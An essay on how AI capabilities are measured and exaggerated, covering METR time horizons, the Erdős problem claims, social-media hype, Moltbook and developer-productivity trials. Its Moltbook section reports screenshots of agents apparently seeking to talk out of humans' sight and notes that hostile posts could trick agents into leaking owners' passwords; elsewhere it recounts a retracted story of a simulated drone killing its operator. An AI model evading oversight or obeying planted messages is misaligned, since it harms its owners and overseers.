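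The judge was still good at ranking the models. Like humans, it put the two new models well above the older ones, and its ranking of all the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was much worse at measuring how far apart the models were. Humans accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted only about 5% more. A developer could use the judge to check whether a new version is better than the last, but its pass rate isn't reliable enough for a client to decide whether to do without a freelancer.

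### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR publishes the best-known time horizons. It estimates them by running a model on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to the results. In the curve's simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

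Huxiu's article on Astra gave horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which make *b* about 0.6. According to the curve, a model with these horizons would complete about a third of the tasks that take an expert a 40-hour week, so the 50% horizon isn't a limit beyond which the model always fails. But its horizon at 99% would be only 19 seconds. That last figure is unreliable, because a few faulty tasks that no model could pass would be enough to produce it. The curve is therefore little help to an accounting firm that needs a 99% success rate.

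METR has little data on the long tasks needed to measure the strongest models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The leading models already succeeded at most of the tasks. When a model passes nearly all of them, the results can show that its horizon is long but not how long. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

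The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its collection in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. *How to game the METR plot* observed that only six tasks in an earlier collection took people two to four hours, and most came from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon by training it for such contests, without making it better at ordinary programming.

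Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple does not always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

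On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

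The update also includes work that no automatic test can grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update does not prove that AI can do a week of a researcher's work, because the week-long horizon mainly reflects tasks with checkable answers.

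The likely cause of that difference is how developers improve models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can recognise success immediately, as in mathematics and much of programming. The same tasks are the easiest to put in a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speed-up it found in AI progress may not extend to work that is harder to check.

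Measuring such work better will be expensive. To time people on a month-long task, METR has to pay each expert for a month, and if the task has no single right answer, it has to pay other experts to judge the results. Models may improve again before the measurements are finished. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* already says that METR may skip some models for lack of capacity.

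Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons expected from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam extrapolated those horizons from models' scores on another index, so the ratios depend on the extrapolation as well as on the chart. Work inside a company is also messier than METR's tasks and probably needs a different measure. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to use a benchmark horizon to forecast how long an employee could leave an AI to work alone.

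### What the scores are good for

Many of these faults affect all models similarly, so they distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR therefore has good evidence that horizons on this kind of task are growing fast, even though it may not know whether a model's horizon is one day or three.

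The harness doesn't explain the recent progress on ARC-AGI-3 either. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. None of these runs used the provider adapter. People who quoted only the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% left out this much larger rise.

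Rankings are most useful when each covers one kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's capabilities index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Scores can also make AI look weaker than it is, as when a harness discards a model's reasoning or a test rejects a correct fix. A benchmark that is too easy has the same effect, but it is harder to notice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can separate models only while they score in the middle of its range, since a very good model and an even better one will both score close to 100%. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, is a recent example. On version 2.1, Cognition reported 92.8% for SWE-2 and 89.9% for Astra,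 so SWE-2, the cheaper model, seemed slightly better. On the much harder version 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Astra 57.9%.

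## How do social media inflate claims about new models?

Most people learn about a new model's scores and demonstrations from social media, often through summaries of other summaries. People tend to leave out the conditions attached to a result when they repeat it, and an exaggerated claim can bring its author more attention than an accurate one. Corrections usually come later, and fewer people have a reason to share them.

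### From a launch to a common belief

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that prepares tax returns. A week before the launch, it gives the agent to twenty people with large followings. It doesn't have to pay them or tell them what to write to get favorable posts, because it can pick people who liked the last version, and they know they might not be invited again after a harsh review. Their posts appear within minutes of the launch, before anyone else has tested the agent. One of them writes that the agent did her tax return in four minutes without a mistake, and adds that she has one employer and no investments. A stranger reposts her claim with a screenshot but leaves out how simple her taxes are. By evening, someone with half a million followers has posted that AI has made accountants obsolete.

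If the platform ranks posts by engagement, it may show the last of these posts to far more people than the first, partly because accountants are replying to it angrily. Three weeks later, an accounting firm tests the agent on 200 returns and finds that it got 120 right. This result is the most useful information so far, but it interests mainly accountants, and everyone else remembers the claim that AI can do taxes.

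The company gets free advertising, and its investors' shares may rise in value. The early testers gain followers by being first. The person who announced the end of accountancy may earn money from the post, since X pays some users according to the engagement their posts attract. Nobody involved had to lie, and the worst exaggeration came from someone the company had never contacted.

Companies also pay for some posts about AI. In *Please stop the AI Confidence Theater*, Verna (2026) complained about people who boast that AI has changed their lives. Verna, who works at an AI company, had started asking such people to show what they meant, and mostly saw basic uses such as summarising messages and answering emails. The post carried an advertisement for Firecrawl, which sells web data for AI agents. Verna labelled it clearly, so readers could allow for it. But there is no good estimate of how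 much of the praise for new models is paid for, or how often people hide the payment.

In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) is more concerned with who gains from hype than with whether it is accurate. Green argues that hype is harmful because it helps the AI industry gather money and power, and that the right response is organised opposition rather than better-informed readers. That may be good political advice, but an accounting firm would still need to know how many tax returns an AI agent gets right.

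### The ten Erdős problems

In October 2025, a true claim about GPT-5 and problems posed by Paul Erdős became a false one within a few posts. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists these problems on a website and marks them as "open" or "solved". According to eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on 12 October that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search", and explained that it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems "listed as open" and had found significant partial progress on eleven others.

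Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, relayed this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that they had all been open for decades.

The important change was that Sellke's "listed as open" became "previously unsolved" in Weil's post. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil later said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, Sherwood News reported. The phrase "found solutions" made the post easy to misread, because it can mean either working out solutions or looking them up. The Decoder criticised Bubeck for using the same phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had done.

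In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words such as "reasoning" and "agent", which have a narrow technical meaning and a more impressive everyday one. They argue that AI companies benefit when the public hears the everyday meaning, and can retreat to the technical one if challenged. They call this "glosslighting", and it doesn't require any intent to deceive. Weil's phrase "found solutions" is ambiguous in a similar way, but his phrase "previously unsolved" was false on any reading.

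Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing", and Weil deleted it. The correction was unusually fast and public because Bloom runs the list and could say with authority what "open" meant, and because OpenAI's rivals were happy to publicize the mistake. A false claim that an agent can run an accounts department would probably have no such critic ready to answer it.

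### What GPT-5 had actually done

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which OpenAI helped write, describes the searches. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that contains dozens of other problems. About 700 papers cite that paper, and checking which of them solved the problem would have taken a person a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page.

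Some of the others needed more than a search engine. The paper that settles problem 515 proves something more general, in different vocabulary, and never mentions Erdős or his question. For problem 750, where the search turned up a partial result, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the short argument connecting it to Erdős's problem. The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief aside in a 1961 paper, and even a published review of that paper missed it. Most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that the researchers could check it.

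Those who mocked OpenAI also exaggerated. In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But the researchers had asked GPT-5 to look for existing solutions, and it identified the papers that contained them.

Olson's description better fits another case in the same OpenAI paper. Two researchers asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, and after several wrong arguments it produced an elegant proof. They were excited until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, though a later query to GPT-5 Pro found his paper. An expert can believe that a model has discovered something when it has reproduced a source without naming it.

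Bloom corrected Weil, but he also wrote that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough", in a reply quoted by Nusca (2025) in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* Mathematicians soon began to record on Bloom's site when GPT-5 and other models had searched for a solution and found none, which is some evidence that a problem is unsolved. Such searches could save a researcher months of work on a question that somebody answered decades ago. But most people who heard about the episode heard either that AI had solved ten great problems or that OpenAI had embarrassed itself.

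### What AI solved later

The correction was soon out of date. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone there to search the literature more carefully. By 4 January the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution.

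*Scientific American*, in a passage reproduced by Human Progress, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October, mostly by finding existing work. Then, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had generally believed since 1946. This time the company published a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed whether the proof was correct and why it mattered. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". OpenAI had also given these experts early access, but they could check every step of the proof.

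Bloom has changed his assessment as the evidence has changed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, written with Adamczewski, he still describes many of the AI-solved problems as obscure ones solved with familiar methods. But he calls the solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance problem, "a watershed moment". Quoting his 2025 reply as proof that AI can only look things up therefore misrepresents his current view.

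Counts of solved problems can still mislead. In May, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that these were nine formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The statements covered seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them.

On 6 October 2026, almost a year after Weil's post, OpenAI published hundreds of new results from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company took advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the results and set up a procedure for revising the papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 major open problems the model attempted. About 63% of the results solve the whole problem, and another 27% solve special cases.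 OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days.

A post saying that AI had solved 372 open problems in a day would overstate the result, because only about 234 were full solutions. It would be accurate to post that AI had failed on more than 90% of the problems, but doing so would omit that no human had solved them either. The 372 results may well be the largest contribution to mathematics ever published in a single day.

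Controlled tests from the same season can support opposite headlines too. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open Erdős problems that Bloom had chosen as especially hard and interesting, with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the others solved none. First Proof (2026) tested Astra on ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven, and a system built around it solved nine. Astra can often prove results that a specialist could prove in a short paper, but it can seldom prove those that specialists have failed to prove for decades.

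### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published an essay that drew tens of millions of views on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when Covid was already spreading but most people had not noticed. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job and that other office workers would soon have the same experience. He gave a range of one to five years but thought less was more likely.

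Gary Marcus made two fair criticisms of Shumer's essay. It was full of vivid anecdotes but gave no data to show that AI could build complex software without errors, and it used METR's time horizons without explaining that they refer to a 50% success rate.

One of the more detailed checks was *Fact checking AI claims* by Nicolle Weeks, who writes a newsletter on AI and work and is director of AI communications at the insurer Manulife. Weeks agreed with Shumer that AI was improving fast and that people who had tried only free chatbots were judging it by old versions, and found his account of his own working day believable. But Weeks thought the experience of an AI company's head, with access to the best models, was a poor guide to the typical office worker's.

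Weeks rejected the comparison with Covid because the virus forced the whole world to react within weeks, whereas companies choose when to adopt AI and usually take years. Weeks cited a survey of chief executives in which 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return and only 12% had both higher revenue and lower costs. Shumer correctly quoted OpenAI's statement that AI had helped to develop its own successor, but Weeks thought he had read too much into it. Weeks took it to mean that AI assisted human researchers with tasks such as debugging.

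Ten months later, Shumer looks closer to the truth about what AI can do, and Weeks about its effect on the economy. Weeks accepted that time horizons were doubling roughly every seven months, but by November METR's updated estimate was about 3.6 months. The Bun port in May was also much like the work Shumer had described, although its engineer was busy throughout. On the economy, Weeks cited a survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily, and Gallup's figure for AI use in the third quarter was still only 16%. The surveys differ, but neither suggests a change as sudden as the one in 2020. However, most of the one to five years that Shumer gave is still to come.

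Readers also had reason to be careful with Shumer's claims. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world, citing benchmark scores. Independent testers could not reproduce the scores with the version he released, and he apologised for getting ahead of himself. Few of the people who received the essay from a worried relative would have known about this. The essay could still be right, but his history is a good reason to look for the same claims from people with a better record.

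### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, was a forum much like Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post, while people watched. Within days, screenshots spread on X that seemed to show agents founding a religion, complaining about their owners and looking for ways to talk without humans reading along. Some well-known AI researchers shared them with amazement, and others took them as a sign that AI was starting to organise itself.

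But a screenshot of a Moltbook post couldn't show who had written it. An agent might have written it after only a general instruction to take part, its owner might have told it to write about a religion, or a person might have posted it under an agent's name. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to tell these cases apart, and that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents. It also found that anyone who knew where to look could access the site's database.

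Even a post that an agent wrote unprompted would be weak evidence that the agent wanted privacy. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including science fiction about rebellious machines and forums where people complain about their bosses. An agent on a forum for agents could easily produce something similar. The screenshots included neither the agent's instructions nor a record of what it had read beforehand, and somebody would have needed both to find out what had happened.

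Moltbook showed that thousands of people were willing to connect agents to a public site where strangers could write messages for those agents to read. A hostile message might trick an agent into revealing its owner's passwords or files. This danger was less exciting than the idea of a machine religion, but there was much better evidence for it.

### Do exaggerated posts get more attention?

Research on politics suggests that emotional posts spread further. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame" or "evil", was associated with about 20% more retweets. Researchers who later repeated the analysis on other sets of tweets did not always find the effect. In 2021 Steve Rathje and colleagues studied 2.7 million posts by American news outlets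 and members of Congress. The odds that people would share a post rose by about 67% with each word that referred to the opposing political side.

In *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (October 2026), Yu, Chen and Wang measured exaggerated language in 13,060 recent posts from 330 accounts on six platforms. They used word lists and a language model to look for five features: inflated importance, attempts to frighten readers about their own future, claims of exclusive knowledge, emotionally loaded language, and labels such as "BREAKING". For each account, they calculated the percentage of posts with each feature, then averaged the five percentages to get a score. The average score was 7.74 on X, compared with 0.78 for newsletters and other feeds.

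Most of the difference came from the replies under posts on X. Authors' own posts scored 2.17, and the top five replies together scored 7.65. Five replies contain more words than one post, however, and when the researchers cut them to the same length, the replies scored only about 1.5 times as high. Someone who scrolls down after reading a careful post about a new model may therefore remember the excitement or contempt in the replies better than the post.

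The researchers could measure engagement only on the Chinese platform Weibo. There, posts with at least one of the five features got about 20% more reposts and 22% more likes than other posts by the same account. But this result rests on 134 posts, and the same events may have caused both the strong language and the attention.

The study is weak evidence about AI hype in particular. Only four of its 31 accounts that cover AI were on X. Those four had the lowest average score of any topic on X, at 3.6, compared with 12.6 for politics. But four accounts are far too few to show that people on X write about AI more calmly than about other topics, and the researchers did not select the accounts at random.

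The method also has trouble with the kind of exaggeration that matters most here, because the software detects wording and doesn't check facts. Weil's post about the Erdős problems had no loaded language and no urgent label, so it would probably have scored zero. Posts about AI often try to frighten readers about their own jobs, but on this feature the software's ratings hardly ever matched those of human judges. Exaggerated posts about new models seem likely to get more views than accurate ones, but none of the three studies tested this, and nobody has shown how large the effect is.

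### Alarm and mockery

Frightening stories about AI can spread the same way flattering ones do. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Doctorow (2023) recounts in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* that the colonel then admitted he "mis-spoke" and that nobody had run the simulation, which was a thought experiment. The retraction got much less attention than the story.

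Doctorow argues that such stories spread because they help to sell AI, since a machine dangerous enough to kill its operator must also be powerful enough to be worth buying. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI executives and researchers who warn of human extinction. Alarm can help to sell AI, but that motive explains only some of the alarm. The colonel was not selling drones, and many people who issue warnings have no AI products to sell. Warnings can also lead to regulation, which AI companies may not want.

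Mockery of new models also gets attention. OpenAI's Sam Altman had compared GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD, but within hours of its release in August 2025, people were sharing screenshots in which it counted three b's in "blueberry". Altman explained the next day that the software that decides how much reasoning a question needs had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", so some of the first impressions were of a faulty service. The miscounting was real but a poor guide to the model's other abilities, since two months later the same family of models was finding forgotten proofs in German.

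Ridicule can also spread from false claims to the people who find AI useful. The sociologist Mark Carrigan worried about this in *The ugly pathologisation of 'AI boosters'* (Carrigan, 2025), a response to the critic Ed Zitron's attack on "AI boosters". Carrigan agreed with some of the attack, but feared that the label would soon cover anyone who willingly uses a language model. He thought the style of argument on social media was partly responsible. UnHerd quoted François Chollet's description of the excitement about AI as a "mass psychosis". The phrase is easy to repost, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether the excited person is describing something that works.

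## How do enthusiasm and identity affect judgement of AI?

People can misjudge how much AI helps them, even on work they know well. The best evidence is on software developers, because METR both timed them and asked how much time they thought AI had saved.

### Slower, but feeling faster

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet,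 which were among the best models of early 2025.

The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought AI had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI. With so few people, the measurement is rough, and the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even if it was only 2%, the developers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they were not bad at estimating time in general. The effect of AI is harder to judge because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Work with AI may also have seemed quicker because it felt easier. Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking what the AI had produced, which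 some said took less effort.

People can also underestimate AI's help. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which developers used GitHub Copilot for a small, self-contained programming task. They finished 56% faster with AI but estimated the gain at about 35%. Across studies, however, the errors seem to favour AI. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that positive results were most common when researchers relied on people's impressions, while objective measurements produced many more neutral and negative results.

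### Developers who would not work without AI

The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that its results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

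Some developers refused to take part in the trial. In a survey, 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks. One told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, because he might have to do them by hand. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five of her ten tasks but makes no difference to the other five. If she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with, the measured time saving will be zero.

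METR's results came from 57 developers. Among the ten who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. But developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it saves time, because those in the first trial also believed it saved them time, and the measurements contradicted this. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

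People soon overstated or understated the update's findings. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that presented it as proof of an 18% boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, described the original developers' result as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up. METR's own view, given in its *Progress Report* (2026), is that newer models speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

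METR has since tried giving everyone AI and varying only the model, so nobody had to give up AI or had that reason to refuse. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, people had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But the pilot covers only one task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

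Surveys are easier to run, but respondents' beliefs about AI can again affect the results. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Both could be true, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of three days and count that as a huge gain in speed, even though the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

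METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more realistic or too cautious. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Why AI can seem better than it is

People tend to take fluent language as a sign of understanding. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. In a passage quoted in Bonard's *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), he wrote that he was "startled to see how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with it. Even people who could find out how it worked credited it with understanding. This tendency is usually called the ELIZA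 effect, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) applies the term to ChatGPT.

Believing that a program has feelings is different from believing that it can prepare a tax return. A 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, which is more relevant to work, found that people had more confidence in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though the longer explanations were no more accurate. A client may trust a model's three clear paragraphs about a deduction more than an accountant's one hesitant sentence, even when only the accountant is right.

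Weizenbaum also described the opposite mistake. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes him as writing that once somebody explains how a program works, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer stops thinking of it as intelligent. People make a similar mistake when they learn that language models predict the next piece of text and conclude that they can't do anything difficult. ELIZA was as simple as its explanation suggested, but an employer can learn very little about the quality of a modern model's work from a one-line description of how the model works.

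Novelty can add to the appeal. In 1983 James Kulik and colleagues combined studies of computer-based teaching in secondary schools and found larger benefits in short studies than in long ones. Pupils may have worked harder while the computers were new, although short studies may also have differed in other ways. A new AI model can also cause early excitement because people first try it on tasks that the old model failed. They notice improvements quickly, while problems like the ever-growing rulebook in Mollick's trial take days to appear.

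Effort can also make people value a result more. Michael Norton and colleagues found in 2012 that people who folded their own paper cranes and frogs valued them almost as highly as an expert's, while other people thought the amateurs' work was nearly worthless. Somebody who has spent three weekends writing instructions for an agent may overrate its work too. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. They may have been justifying the effort they had put in, but they may also have become better at using the tools, or have kept using them because they worked.

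People can also easily overrate AI in a field they don't know. Before METR's first trial, 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Their predictions were less accurate than the developers' own, even though they had a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but people whose skills were far from the field did the actual work 13% worse than experts. An outsider who judged by the brainstorming would wrongly conclude that AI had made them as capable as an expert.

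Finally, people sometimes reason in ways that protect their group or their reputation, which psychologists call identity-protective reasoning. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a table of numbers to interpret, which was about either a skin cream or whether gun bans reduce crime. People who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream version, but on the gun ban version they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. A replication published in 2021 did not clearly confirm that being good with numbers makes the bias worse. These studies were not about AI, but people judging AI may have similar motives. A manager who persuaded the board to spend millions on AI has a reason to look for flaws in a disappointing result. An impressive result gives the same motive to a professor who has taught for years that language models are a dead end.

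### Who has a stake in the answer

Investors and employees of AI companies benefit most directly if people believe in AI. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, announced early in the year that "AGI is here, now". Its *2026* calls agents that can work for a long time "functionally AGI" and gives coding agents as the first example. Consultants have a stake too. Forrester, which advises companies on technology, published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025 and later declared that AGI had arrived but was "barely competent". Publishing criteria in advance is good practice, but it gives a firm a reason to want them to be met.

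Other people have reasons to hope that AI fails. An illustrator may be losing clients to image generators, and a writer may have thousands of subscribers who pay to read that AI is a bubble. Marcus's ten requirements for AGI are the terms of a bet, so he has a reason to interpret them strictly, though the bet also makes it harder for him to change them unnoticed.

The views of people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe are harder to predict. When the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, many of them disagreed, including Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. They disagreed even though their concern would seem more urgent if AI were that powerful.

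Some people are loyal to a particular AI laboratory, much as others are to a football team. The blogger Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, states his bias at the start but says that OpenAI's model is a level above Anthropic's. This is better evidence than praise for Anthropic's model would have been, because his loyalty would have pushed him the other way. But he wrote it six days after Astra came out, he was annoyed by the usage limits on his Anthropic subscription, and he tested the model only on his own system. His account is a good reason for people with similar work to try Astra, but they can't learn from it how often the model would succeed for them.

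People with a motive to believe a claim may still be right. Anthropic's researchers have an interest in believing that Claude speeds up their work. When the company released Opus 4.5, heavy users on its staff reported a median gain of two times and a mean above three. The AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, as quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong. METR later spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

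METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't prove that the staff were right, since how fast models improve is different from how fast each researcher works. Its estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. But anyone who dismissed the idea of a large speed-up because it came from Anthropic's employees would now have to explain the findings of people who don't work there.

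### How promises attract money and allies

The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology affect its development. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. For example, a laboratory says AGI is possible within a few years. Investors give it money, engineers leave other jobs to join it, and a chipmaker builds factories to supply it. Rivals then feel they must make the same promise or lose their own investors. By then, many people have a reason to defend the promise, including some who doubted it at first.

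A vague promise can unite more people than an exact one. Sequoia recounts that when it asked leading researchers to define AGI, they said they each had a different definition but would "know it when we see it". An investor who hopes for software that replaces office workers and a scientist who hopes for cures for diseases can both support the same laboratory. They would discover their disagreement only if somebody had to decide whether the promise had been kept.

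Promises can also help bring about what they predict. The standard example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around it because they expected competitors to keep up, and their spending helped sustain the doubling for decades. Similarly, money raised on the promise of AGI pays for the computers and researchers that improve the models. So a claim that is good marketing when someone makes it can become accurate two years later.

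Users who are loyal to a technology can be more confident in it than the people who build it. Donald MacKenzie noticed this while studying missile guidance for a 1990 book. The engineers who produced the test results knew how uncertain the results were, and opponents distrusted them, but people who were committed to the missiles and only read the results had few doubts. A fan of an AI laboratory who reads its launch posts but has never designed a benchmark is in much the same position.

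### "AGI is Here"

In February 2026 a programmer named Gordon posted *AGI is Here* on LessWrong, where many people discuss the risks of AI. He had been using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for about two weeks. He gave four criteria he thought he would have chosen in 2018: an AGI should be able to think, plan, achieve goals, and attempt most tasks a human can. He thought the new models clearly met the first three. They could not make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed this more on their harnesses than on the models. He called the models "minimum viable AGI".

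One critic objected that Gordon gave no examples to support any of this. Gordon replied that his readers used the same models and mostly seemed to agree. Another reader then said that he completely disagreed but hadn't thought it worth commenting, and that this was probably common. This is a strong objection, because people excited about a post have more reason to reply than people who find it unconvincing. Agreement in the comments is therefore poor evidence of agreement among readers.

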